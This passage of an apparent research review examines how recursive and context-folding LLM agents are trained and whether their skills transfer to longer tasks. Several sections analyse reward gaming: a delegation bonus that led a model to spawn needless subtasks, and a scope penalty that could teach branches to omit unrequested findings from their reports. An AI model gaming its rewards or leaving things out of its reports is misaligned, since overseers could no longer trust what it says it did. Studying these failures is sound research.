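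On 50 test questions from DeepDive, a set of web research questions, the recursive agent answered 20 correctly (40%) and the single agent answered 12 (24%). With so few questions, chance could account for a good part of the difference. The recursive agent was 18 times slower on the questions that both answered, and it processed 561,000 tokens per question, compared with 20,000 for the single agent. Each search in DeepDive tends to depend on the one before, so running child agents in parallel saved little time.

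On the easy task of finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### Local rewards and the bonus for delegation

Gandhi and colleagues tested the parts of RAO in shorter training runs on medium crafting tasks. The table gives the share of test tasks solved after 100 training steps.

| | Weighted by depth | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
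| Each node has its own success reward | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Every node gets the root's reward | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Local rewards added 10 points with the depth weights and 14 without them. The depth weights added more, 14 points with local rewards and 18 without. A child that learns only from the root's result can therefore still improve, as in AsyncThink, but more slowly. The crafting game is the best case for local rewards because its checker doesn't make mistakes. On OOLONG-Real and DeepDive, GPT-5-mini judged the children's work, and no corresponding test measured how much its judgments helped.

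In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the children's success rate in the bonus with the number of successful children. The model learned to launch many easy subtasks that it didn't need. The number of subagents and the time per training step kept rising, and after step 40 the success rate on the actual tasks dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the bonus used the children's success rate.

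Rewarding delegation can thus make a model delegate far too much, while serial collapse in Kimi's training is the opposite failure, too little delegation. RAO's success rate and AsyncThink's cap both limit what a model can gain from extra calls, but neither measures whether the calls were the right ones.

### Scoring subtasks that have no checker

RAO depends on checking whether each child succeeded, but most subtasks that a model makes up don't come with a test. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* with a method called SERA, in which the parent writes a rubric for each subtask, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to one. The parent must write the rubric before the child starts, so it can't fit the criteria to the child's output.

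When the child finishes, a separate call to the same model judges whether the child completed its subtask. If not, the score is zero. Otherwise, the call scores each criterion between 0 and 1 and takes the weighted sum. For a slice of the server log, a rubric might give a weight of 0.6 to listing every warning, 0.3 to naming each machine and time, and 0.1 to keeping the report short. A child that gets 0.5 for listing the warnings and 1 on the other two criteria scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. This score replaces the pass-or-fail reward that RAO would give the child. The root's reward still comes from an exact check of the whole task.

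A model that both writes the criteria and has to meet them could simply learn to write easy ones. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues don't train the rubrics on the task reward. At certain points in training, they copy the state of the environment and have the model attempt the same subtask eight times. An outside checker or another model labels each attempt as a success or failure. For every pair with one success and one failure, the rubric incurs the loss

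$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_{\text{success}} + s_{\text{failure}})$$

where $s$ is the rubric's score and $\delta$ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.9 for the success and 0.5 for the failure give a loss of zero. Scores of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3. The rubric doesn't have to predict how hard a subtask is, only to rank good attempts above bad ones.

A further reward is for how the model divides the task. If the root succeeds, each delegation gets a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves (calls that started no others) below it. A delegation that leads to 4 of 10 leaves gets 0.4. This reward applies only to the tokens that state the subtask. If the root fails, every delegation gets zero. In principle, splitting a delegation's work into needless pieces would raise its reward, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that counting all leaves equally is a limitation.

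SERA was tested with Qwen3-4B on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which agents share ingredients and tools and can get in each other's way. Subtasks in the cooking game have no checker, so RAO used a judge model for every child. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained single agent | 23.1 | 13.0 |
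| Untrained recursive agent | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| Trained single agent (CISPO) | 33.1 | 38.9 |
| RAO | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| SERA, rubrics untrained, no leaf reward | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| SERA, rubrics trained, no leaf reward | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| SERA, complete | 74.3 | 65.1 |

The table also shows results for the same recursive agent before training, a comparison missing from Gandhi and colleagues' main tests. Letting Qwen3-4B call itself added only three or four points, while training with RAO added another 43 on the crafting game and 35 on the cooking game. At least for this small model, nearly all the benefit came from training.

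Lyu and colleagues' tests only partly support their conclusion that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, since the same weights do both. When they trained the rubrics but kept RAO's pass-or-fail rewards for the children, the crafting score rose to 72.5, but the cooking score fell to 45.6, well below plain RAO's. Most of the gain on the cooking game therefore seems to come from using the trained rubrics as rewards, and less from any general improvement in judgment.

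The crafting score also depends on how the rubrics are trained. Adding a reward for rubrics that spread their scores widely, whether or not the higher scores went to the successful attempts, lowered it from 74.8 to 65.8. When Kimi K3 wrote and applied the rubrics without further training, the score was 73.1, about the same as with Qwen3-4B's own untrained rubrics (72.3) but 1.7 points lower than with Qwen3-4B's trained rubrics.

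The leaf reward helped only on the cooking game, and mostly on its hardest tasks, where success rose from 5.4% to 22.9%. The subtasks in these tasks depend on each other more than crafting subtasks do, so dividing them poorly does more harm. SERA also reduced calls to the outside judge during training from about 148,000 to 36,000. But training took about 24 hours instead of 13, because the repeated attempts at each subtask had to wait for shared tools and ingredients. Lyu and colleagues have so far tried the method only on this 4-billion-parameter model and these two artificial games, where the root's result can be checked exactly.

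## What does training teach a model to keep and to discard?

Most of the rewards described so far depend on whether a task or subtask succeeded. A model can earn them by searching more, finishing more often or dividing the work better, so a higher score after training doesn't show that the model has become better at choosing what to keep. To show that, we need evidence about its habits and the text it passes on.

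### Unread, dropped and set aside

A fact can be missing from a model's active context for three different reasons:

- **Unread:** The root of an RLM searches the server log for the word "error", and the disk warning on machine 14 doesn't contain it.
- **Dropped:** A branch reads the warning but leaves it out of its return message.
- **Set aside:** The warning is in a variable, a file or a labelled record, and the model can fetch it again.

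When a model reads a fact and then drops it, a researcher can compare what it read with what it passed on. If the model never reads the text, the trajectory has no such record. Setting text aside is safer than dropping it or leaving it unread, but it only helps if something in the active context leads the model back to it.

### How folding behaviour changed with training

Sun and colleagues measured how their folding agent behaved before training, after GRPO with only the outcome reward, and after FoldGRPO, which adds the three penalties.

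| | Untrained | GRPO | FoldGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BrowseComp-Plus** | | | |
| Share of runs finished within the context limit | 0.806 | 0.738 | 0.935 |
| Tokens in the main thread | 12,195 | 22,285 | 7,752 |
| Share of branches that kept to their subtask | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.895 |
| Branches per task | 3.51 | 3.88 | 4.98 |
| Tool calls per task | 12.9 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
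| Share of runs finished within the context limit | 0.781 | 0.612 | 0.962 |
| Tokens in the main thread | 47,475 | 48,908 | 8,885 |
| Share of branches that kept to their subtask | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.754 |
| Branches per task | 3.05 | 3.80 | 5.90 |
| Tool calls per task | 72.8 | 79.5 | 96.5 |

With the outcome reward alone, the main thread on BrowseComp-Plus nearly doubled in length and fewer runs finished. On SWE-bench Verified, the main thread's length barely changed, but the share of finished runs fell by 17 points. With the penalties, the main thread became much shorter on both benchmarks and almost all runs finished. In this experiment, the penalties rather than the outcome reward taught the agent to keep its main thread short. Sun and colleagues added all three penalties together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, though only one targets the length of the main thread.

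The first two SWE-bench lengths are both averages above 47,000 tokens, but the agent's stated context limit is 32,768. Either the limit was different in these runs or the count includes text that was never in the context all at once.

The outcome reward still made the agent more accurate, even though fewer runs finished. If every unfinished BrowseComp-Plus run counts as wrong, finished runs were right about 52% of the time before training, 77% after GRPO and 66% after FoldGRPO. By this rough estimate, GRPO improved the answers, while FoldGRPO's penalties mainly helped more runs finish. Those additional runs probably include harder questions, which could explain the drop from 77% to 66% even if the answers didn't get worse.

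The same estimate doesn't work for SWE-bench Verified, where it would mean that 92% of finished runs succeeded after GRPO. More likely, some repairs passed the tests even though the agent ran out of context before it declared itself finished.

The agent learned to keep its main thread short by working inside branches, but it did more work in total. It made more tool calls than before training, and on the hardest BrowseComp-Plus questions its total output grew during training from about 100,000 tokens to over 160,000.

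### What the scope penalty could reward

These figures measure length, scope and activity, not which facts survived. A main thread of 7,752 tokens may or may not contain the disk warning, and none of the penalties depends on whether it does. GPT-5-nano judges scope from only the branch's prompt and return message.

This could discourage branches from reporting useful information outside their subtasks, although that is an inference Sun and colleagues didn't test. Suppose the main thread asks a branch to list the network errors in part 1 of the log, and the branch also finds the disk warning. If its message mentions the warning, GPT-5-nano may classify the branch as having gone beyond its subtask, which would reduce the reward for each of the branch's tokens by 0.2. Leaving the warning out would make the branch appear to have stayed within its subtask.

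Whether leaving it out pays depends on how often the warning matters. Let $s$ be the chance that the attempt succeeds when the message includes the warning, and let $p$ be the share of those successes that would turn into failures without it. The branch's expected reward is then

$$0.8s \ \text{ with the warning} \qquad\qquad s(1-p) \ \text{ without it}$$

Leaving the warning out gives the higher reward whenever $p$ is below 0.2. So if GPT-5-nano always penalised such mentions, training would favour dropping any unrequested detail that mattered in fewer than one in five successful attempts. It may well penalise them less often, because a passing remark about a disk isn't evidence of much extra work. But if Sun and colleagues measured scope with the same judge, some of the rise in scope from 0.762 to 0.895 could come from branches reporting less of their extra work instead of doing less of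 it.

### Learned habits on OOLONG-Real

During training in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, the recursive agent went through a phase on OOLONG-Real, the test with long game transcripts, when the root printed the entire input and filled its context window. This lasted from about step 40 to step 80, after which the root went back to cutting the transcript into pieces and passing them to copies of itself.

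The outcome reward is well suited to correcting this habit because a root that fills its window will usually fail. Omissions are harder to correct because an attempt can succeed without the missing fact, by luck or because the question didn't depend on it. The reward then reinforces the message that left the fact out.

During testing, the single agent still searched instead of reading. It relied almost entirely on string matching and regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text of a given form, so most of what it missed was in text it never read. Its score fell from 0.351 to 0.129 as the transcripts grew from 55,000 to 175,000 tokens.

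The recursive agent read everything, but its score also fell, from 0.454 to 0.249. Some of its mistakes must have come after the reading, when a copy mislabelled or miscounted something or left something out of its report, or when the root combined the reports badly. Gandhi and colleagues don't separate these causes. They report that almost all successful runs used a single layer of copies, even though the harness allowed two, so the agent learned not to add another round of reports in which details could get lost.

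### Context as an editable file

A folding agent can remove only what lies inside a branch. In *Context Language Models*, Shao and colleagues let the model change any part of its context. An ordinary model can only add to its context $c_t$, while a context language model (CLM) writes the next version itself:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f_\theta(c_t) \ \text{ (ordinary)} \qquad\qquad c_{t+1} = f_\theta(c_t) \ \text{ (CLM)}$$

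Here $f_\theta(c_t)$ is the model's output given the current context, and $\oplus$ means appending. The harness copies the active context into a file and gives the model the file's path. The model can edit the file with ordinary command-line tools, and the edited version becomes its context on the next turn. It can delete a single line, replace a search result with a note, or move a block of text into another file. If it doesn't edit the file, its output is appended to the existing context.

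Without any training, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% on BrowseComp-Plus in this set-up, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. This score was 11.4% higher in relative terms than that of the best alternative, a summarising harness modelled on Codex, and the set-up used 21.5% less computation.

For reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues chose not to reward the model for the number of its edits or the amount of text it removed. Such a reward, they argue, could lead it to make needless edits that discard important information. They rewarded low computing cost instead, and only in successful attempts:

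$$A_i^{\text{eff}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\bar{c} - c_i}{\bar{c}},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

In this formula $c_i$ is the computation used in attempt $i$, including any reprocessing of text after an edit in the middle of the context, and $\bar{c}$ is the average over the successful attempts in the group. Failed attempts get an efficiency advantage of zero, as does the whole group if fewer than two attempts succeed. If two successful attempts use 1 and 3 units of computation, the average is 2, and their efficiency advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Shao and colleagues multiply these by 0.25 and add them to the ordinary advantage of the tokens that manage the context. In a group where half the attempts succeed, a success has an ordinary advantage of 1, so the efficiency term can change it by at most a quarter. Under FoldGRPO, by contrast, an overlong main thread can make a success count as a failure.

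The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions after training it on research questions from another collection. Computation is given in PFLOPs (quadrillions of arithmetic operations) per question.

| | Accuracy before | After | Computation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable context | 28.8% | 42.5% | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| Summarising harness | 34.7% | 42.1% | 4.01 | 2.19 |

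The two trained agents were equally accurate, since 0.4 points is about three questions. The one with the editable context used 39% less computation.

The gain of 13.7 points may overstate the effect of training. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained 9B model scored 39.9% with an editable context, ahead of the summarising harness at 37.7%. The two comparisons used different judges and limits, but the untrained model's scores in them differ by 11 points, nearly as much as the reported gain.

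Shao and colleagues trained the summarising harness on task success alone, and its computation fell by almost half. This bears on the result from Sun and colleagues because an outcome reward can sometimes reduce an agent's computation without any penalty for length. But computation isn't the same as context length, and an agent that makes fewer searches saves computation even if its summaries are no better.

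Shao and colleagues track accuracy and cost during training, but not how the contents of the context change. Their examples of edits come from untrained models. In one research run, the model replaced long results with short entries such as the search query or the document's number, which it could use to fetch the document again. In another, it replaced whole searches with a note that they had found nothing relevant. This saves space, but if the model misjudged a result, the note also makes it less likely to look again. Other edits kept a candidate's name with its document number, or a list of untried ideas.

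The diagnostic tests measure the model's ability to carry out edits more than its judgement. In one, the input marks some lines to be kept word for word and the rest to be deleted. Qwen3.6-27B scored 97.6% on it without any advice on managing its context. In another, the model receives many random values and later has to report some of them, which requires saving them to a file. It scored 38.3% at first, and 74.2% with instructions that Claude Fable 5.1 had developed through repeated trials. In both tests the model is told what it will need, whereas the difficulty with the disk warning is that the model isn't told.

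### Summaries trained end to end

With SUPO, Lu and colleagues train a model's periodic summaries together with its tool calls. If an attempt contains $K$ summaries, they divide it into $K+1$ segments. Leaving out the tool results and the details of clipping, the training signal has the form

$$\hat{A}\,\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid q, m_{k-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_k$ is everything the model writes in segment $k$, and $m_{k-1}$ is the summary it starts from (the first segment has none). Each segment except the last ends with the next summary, so $m_k$ is part of $x_k$. The advantage $\hat{A}$ of the whole attempt then makes all of its summaries more or less likely. Each segment is an ordinary piece of text with a fixed beginning, which lets standard training software process it.

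Summaries are supposed to keep information that is relevant to the task, but the reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. If a summary lists ten facts and one of them leads to the answer, training reinforces all ten equally. Training favors the useful kind of fact only over many attempts, because summaries that contain it succeed more often. The model therefore gets very little signal to keep kinds of facts that are rarely needed.

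*ECHO* (2026) makes the model's choice of what to keep easier to inspect. It rebuilds the context from numbered memories of particular turns, and its main comparison is with SUPO-style summaries. It always keeps the latest three turns, and the model selects up to eight earlier ones. Since each memory points to its source, a researcher can list exactly which turns the model kept, and training can direct credit to them. With a free-form summary, the researcher would first have to work out which parts of the history it draws on.

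Chroma's 20-billion-parameter model Context-1 edits its own context while it searches, then returns a ranked list of documents, rather than a summary, to the model that called it. The caller can still read a passage that Context-1 dropped if the document containing it is on the list.

Training can also target completeness directly. *RECON* (2025) trains a separate model to condense each search result before it enters the agent's context. The summaries used for training are meant to have six qualities, including factual correctness, completeness and coverage. This addresses a gap in the folding penalties, but a thorough summary isn't necessarily the one the agent needs, and it takes more space.

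### What studies of summary content have found

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct check of trained summaries. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a tool for compacting its history whenever it chose. While it worked on coding tasks, GPT-5.5-Codex reviewed its decisions and replaced the bad ones before they took effect. A typical correction added the name of the file to be edited, which the summary had left out. They fine-tuned Qwen on 1,052 of the corrected runs, about half of which taught it to write summaries, and then used GRPO with task success as the only reward.

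The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% with fine-tuning and to 39.6% with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also measured how often summaries left out relevant facts about the task or the code, and how often they failed to give a concrete next action. They report that reinforcement learning improved the model's compaction behaviour without directly rewarding it.

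This seems to conflict with the folding experiment, where the outcome reward made the agent's habits worse. One possible explanation is that the coding agent had been fine-tuned on hundreds of good summaries before reinforcement learning began, so the reward only had to favour the better ones. Sun and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a general model, and the branching tools were described only in its prompt. The studies also measured different things, and a model can write more complete summaries while its main thread still grows.

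The study doesn't show whether the model keeps facts that will matter later. While the training runs were being collected, GPT-5.5-Codex had access only to the history up to the current step. It could detect that a summary lacked the file's name, but it would have had no more basis than the agent for restoring a disk warning that nothing had yet linked to the failure.

Repeated actions are another sign of lost information, and detecting them doesn't require a judge. In *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a collection of tool-use problems. With its full history, it got into a loop of repeated actions in 29.0% of tasks. With rolling summaries, which replaced its history at 4,096 tokens, it looped in 57.3% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. The increase in loops is much too large to be chance, though the drop in success is only about 20 tasks.

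The model looped in 52.0% of tasks when the summary format was built around a trace of past actions, and in 50.0% to 51.7% with three other formats. So either it didn't record its actions properly when told to, or it didn't use the record afterwards. Loops can show that something went wrong around a summary, but they don't establish that a particular fact was missing from it.

*RECAP* (2026) rewards summaries that preserve the model's behaviour. After writing a summary, the model continues from the shortened context for one segment. The training software compares its behaviour there with what the same model would do given the full history. The larger the difference, which the paper calls behaviour distortion, the lower the reward for the summary. FoldAct's consistency loss also compares the two contexts, but it trains only the steps after the summary, while RECAP trains both those steps and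 the summary.

This is close to a direct measure of what a summary lost, but it covers only the next segment. If the agent reads the disk warning in the first tenth of the log, it will probably read the second tenth in the same way whether or not the summary mentions the warning. The distortion is then close to zero. The difference appears only in the eighth tenth, when the agent learns that machine 14 failed, and by then there have been several more summaries.

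### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would have to separate training's effect on what a model writes in its messages from its other effects. The untrained agent, the GRPO-trained agent and the FoldGRPO-trained agent could each write a return message for the same set of branch transcripts, cut off just before that message. Since all three would have read the same text, any difference in the messages' content would come from what each agent chose to keep.

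Each transcript would contain planted facts of known kinds. In the server log, these could be a network error that the branch was asked to find, a disk warning on machine 14 that it wasn't asked about, and a similar warning on machine 9. The rest of the log would come in two versions, one in which machine 14 fails and one in which machine 9 does. The model couldn't predict which version it was in, so learning that disk warnings on machine 14 matter wouldn't be enough to do well. For each fact, a script would check whether the message states it, says where to find it, or does neither. The messages would need the same length limit, because a longer message can include more facts even if the model is no better at selecting them.

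The second half of the test would measure how much the omissions lower the success rate. One fixed agent would try to finish the task from each message in three forms: as written, with the missing fact added, and with an irrelevant fact of the same length added. Suppose it succeeded 40% of the time with the original message, 70% with the missing fact and 41% with the irrelevant one. The omission would then have lowered the success rate by about 30 points, and the extra text alone could not explain the difference. With success rates near 50%, about 175 independent runs of each form would be enough to detect a 15-point difference 80% of the time.

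Parts of this already exist. The CompactionRL experiment that changed only the summary writer also held the agent fixed, but it compared different models, not one model before and after training. *ContextPilot* (2026) uses branch sampling during training to find which context edits were critical, and a researcher could apply the same idea to return messages. The choice of model would matter too. In a case study with Qwen3-4B, *ACM* (2026) found that the effects of context management become measurable only once a model is strong enough to sustain long runs on hard tasks.

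If the FoldGRPO agent's messages kept more of the unrequested facts than the other two agents' messages, or more often said where to find them, training would have taught it something about what to keep. If they kept the requested errors but fewer of the other warnings, the scope penalty would be the first explanation to check. If all three agents' messages kept the same facts, the gains from training would have to come from how the agent searches and divides its work.

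## Does the skill carry over to longer and different tasks?

Training is much more useful if a model can learn a skill on short tasks, which take less compute, and then apply it to long ones. Two earlier results suggest this is possible. The agent in *Recursive Agent Optimization* trained on medium crafting tasks and solved 88% of the hard ones, and RLM-Qwen3-8B improved on benchmarks unrelated to its training data. A plausible explanation is that a model can handle a task ten times as long by making ten times as many calls, each about as long as those it made in training. Two theoretical papers examine this idea in a simplified setting.

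### A formal model of calls and returns

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li define a recursive model made up of one language model and a stack of contexts, called frames. The model can see only the top frame. To make a call, it writes a question between two special call tokens, which pauses the current frame and puts a new one containing only the question on top. To return, it writes an answer between two return tokens, which removes the top frame and adds the answer to the one below.

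Suppose the task is to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result:

| Step | Active frame | What the model does | Frames on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | Calls square(double(2)) | 1 |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | Calls double(2) | 2 |
| 3 | double(2) | Returns 4 | 3 |
| 4 | The square, with the answer 4 | Returns 6, the last digit of 16 | 2 |
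| 5 | The sum, with the answer 6 | Returns 7 | 1 |

Unlike an RLM, the stack-based model has no REPL to store text in. Its children can make further calls with no limit on depth.

### How much active context recursion needs

Let $n$ be the length of the input and $S(n)$ the length of active context available, with $S(n) \geq n$. The main theorem is

$$\mathsf{TIME}\big(2^{O(S(n))}\big) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}\big(O(S(n))\big)$$

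The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. The right side is the set that a stack-based recursive model can solve with an active context proportional to $S(n)$, however deep its calls go and however many tokens it writes. The table compares this model with other methods with the same active context.

| Method | Problems it can solve | Class if $S$ is polynomial in $n$ |
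|---|---|---|
| One growing sequence | Those that take about $S$ steps, and at most about $S^2$ | P |
| Any method confined to one sequence, such as summarising | At most those that need about $S$ units of memory | PSPACE |
| Recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need about $S$ units of memory | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take up to about $2^S$ steps | EXPTIME |

A summarising agent can also work for very long, but everything it still needs has to fit in its context after each summary. Deep recursion removes that restriction because the model can recompute a fact instead of storing it. Complexity theorists widely believe that EXPTIME contains problems outside PSPACE.

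In the proof, the model simulates a simple computer whose memory is a row of cells. To find out what cell $p$ contains after step $t$, the model needs only a few facts about step $t-1$, so it calls itself to get them. Those calls make further calls until they reach the starting state, which the input determines. Each frame has to hold the input and the numbers $p$ and $t$, but not the computer's memory. For a computation of a million steps, $t$ takes about 20 binary digits.

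Saving context this way can require far more computation. If each question leads to three questions about the previous step, going back 20 steps produces $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, calls at the last level alone. At most 441 different questions come up in total, but the basic model doesn't store answers for reuse. The stack may also need as many frames as the computation has steps.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also assumes that the input fits in the active context, so it doesn't help with longer prompts. Context folding and single-level recursion belong in the fixed-depth row, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to beat summarising. If they do, it must be because they are easier for models to learn or to carry out reliably.

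Two experiments tested recursion on problems longer than those in training. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve logic puzzles by backtracking. For each puzzle, the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A frame contains the puzzle and the values chosen so far, and a child tries one more value. After training on puzzles with up to 30 conditions, the model answered 98% of easy puzzles correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions.

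The score of 64% on 100 hard puzzles is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but much worse than the scores on familiar lengths. Larger models scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles, but they weren't trained on the backtracking procedure, so we can't attribute the difference to recursion.

The second experiment is a fairer comparison. Three copies of a 3.18-million-parameter model learned to reproduce a solver's search on a 4×4 Go board, each from a different written format. The chain-of-thought copy kept every step in one sequence. The copy using PENCIL, a summarising method, also kept one sequence but erased finished steps.

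| Format | Same length as training | Longer searches | Largest active context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The middle columns show the percentage of searches that the model reproduced exactly. Recursion helped most on longer searches, but the model still got more than 60% of them wrong. The benefit also looks smaller if only the final answer counts. On searches of familiar length, all three copies named the right winner in more than 96% of cases, sometimes through an invalid search.

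### When hiding the rest of the context helps

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether isolation changes what a model learns, rather than how much context it saves. Despite the title, they study the stack-based model, not the RLM. They compare two learners trained on the same runs. The chain-of-thought learner sees the complete trace, including the work of finished calls, while the recursive learner sees only the active frame.

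They assume that the correct next token depends only on the active frame. They also assume that each learner chooses the simplest rule that fits all its training data, where simplicity means the number of bits needed to describe the rule. Let $k$ be the length in bits of the simplest correct rule that reads only the active frame. If the test data come from the same distribution as the $m$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the errors satisfy

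$$\text{error}_{\text{recursive}} \leq \frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{error}_{\text{CoT}} \leq \frac{(Ck + C_0)\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}$$

where $C$ and $C_0$ are constants that don't depend on the task. The bounds are similar because a chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one. It can use the call and return tokens to work out which text belongs to the active frame, then apply the same rule to that text. This takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant.

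Suppose the rule takes 10,000 bits and there are a million training examples. With $\delta = 0.05$, the recursive learner's error is at most 0.7%. If imitation triples the length of the rule, the chain-of-thought learner's error is at most 2.1%. More data lowers both limits, so with enough data, isolation offers little advantage on familiar data. It can still help when data are limited, which may explain the gap on familiar Go searches.

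This changes when the test data differ from the training data. The complete trace may allow a shortcut, a simpler rule that happens to work on every training example. For instance, an early call may always return the same number as the final answer in the training data. The chain-of-thought learner can then copy that number instead of doing the calculation, while the recursive learner can't because the number isn't in its active frame.

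Yang and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this kind must fail somewhere. If the chain-of-thought learner finds a rule shorter than every frame-only rule that fits the data, then there is some training subproblem that the rule solves inside the original trace but gets wrong when given the subproblem alone. Otherwise, the rule would also fit the data when applied only to active frames. It would then be a frame-only rule that fits the data, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than all such rules.

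The recursive learner is guaranteed to solve any subproblem whose frame appeared in training, whatever larger task surrounds it. The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems, such as a child call reading a new slice of a server log, however similar the slice is to those in training.

The assumption that the active frame contains everything relevant can also fail, as it does for the disk warning on machine 14. Isolation hides irrelevant text that could mislead the child, but it also hides relevant text.

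Yang and colleagues tested the theory by training small Transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions like the one above. On test expressions from the training distribution, the recursive learner needed fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought learner caught up. They then trained both on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Trace length, relative to the longest in training | Recursive | Chain of thought |
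|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The answers are single digits, so 10% is about what guessing would give. The recursive learner's accuracy fell most on the longest traces, where some individual frames were longer than any in training. This fits the theory, which doesn't guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar frames.

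Another experiment used training data with six planted shortcuts that were absent from the test data. The chain-of-thought learner's accuracy dropped from almost 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and in 70% to 99% of cases it gave the answer that the shortcut predicted. The recursive learner scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, but all six shortcuts were placed outside the active frame by design. Real training data may also contain shortcuts inside the frame, which isolation wouldn't remove.

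### Longer versions of the same task

Sun and colleagues tested whether their folding agent could open more branches than it had in training, where tasks used at most ten. When they combined 50 questions into one task, the agent opened 32.6 branches on average. It had therefore learned to keep branching while work remained rather than stop at a familiar number. The average works out to about two branches for every three questions, so the agent must have put several questions in one branch or answered some in the main thread. The number of branches doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

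Zhang and Khattab proposed a general explanation for this kind of transfer in a July 2026 blog post and developed it into a longer paper with Souradip Chakraborty, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026). In the paper, they describe a good harness as one that keeps every call "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call receives a prompt of a kind the model can already handle, even if the task as a whole is new.

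Suppose a root has learned to process a log of 32,000 tokens by splitting it into slices and adding up its children's counts. With a log of 256,000 tokens, its loop runs eight times as long, but each child's prompt looks the same. The root's prompt barely changes either, because the log is stored in a variable. An ordinary agent would have to work with a much longer history than any it saw in training.

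This is looser than the guarantee from Yang and colleagues, which covers only frames that appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues count any prompt the model can answer reasonably well, and a prompt has to be tested to see whether it qualifies.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They compared four set-ups: the model alone, an RLM at recursion depth 1, CodeAct with the text in a variable but no subcalls, and Pi, a coding agent that can start subagents and keep the text in a file. Length increased most on MRCR, where training used 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two similar passages and the test used two to four million tokens with eight.

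The model by itself often earned the highest reward on the short training tasks, but its scores on the long versions didn't rise to match. The RLM learned more slowly, and its scores on the long versions closely followed its training scores.

MRCR is the most extreme case, but not the hardest. CodeAct also transferred well on it without any subcalls, since a program that finds the right passage in 64,000 tokens can find it in four million. The same was true of GraphWalks, which involves tracing connections through a network. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are more informative because they require labelling entries by meaning, which a program can't easily do. On these tasks the RLM needed subcalls, and it transferred better than the other set-ups.

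Pi could use subagents, but on short tasks it learned habits that stopped working as the text grew, such as having subagents read fixed portions of the text or writing out long lists by hand. The comparison with the RLM isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues trained both Pi's root and its subagents but only the RLM's root. Still, it suggests that a skill transfers when the model has learned a procedure that doesn't depend on length, such as a loop over all the slices.

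To check their explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens the root's trajectories on long tasks shared with successful training trajectories. The overlap was greater in set-ups that kept the text out of the root's context. Some of this overlap is automatic, because a root that never reads the text has fewer tokens that can differ. Pi's trajectories on OOLONG also resembled those from training, but its scores still fell. However, the RLM's children labelled OOLONG entries about as accurately in the test as in training, which the explanation requires.

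Even when every call looks like one from training, errors in individual calls can make the final answer wrong. If each child's count is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the total is right about 90% of the time with ten slices and 45% with 80. A root can reduce the problem by checking its children's work.

### Different tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks that differ in subject but can be split into parts in the same way. In one test, the RLM trained on OOLONG questions about classifying short questions by type, then had to classify messages in a spam collection. In another, it trained on finding texts with a similar writing style, then had to find similar mathematics problems. In the third, it trained on opinions on Twitter and was tested on errors in language model transcripts. The RLM transferred best in all three tests.

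*Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) describes Ben Burtenshaw's reproduction of the first of these. Burtenshaw trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on 32,000-token inputs from the question-type task, and the skill carried over to 256,000-token inputs of the same task and 128,000-token inputs of the spam task. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one model or training run, but the reproduction covers the same two tasks, and Hurley gives no scores for it.

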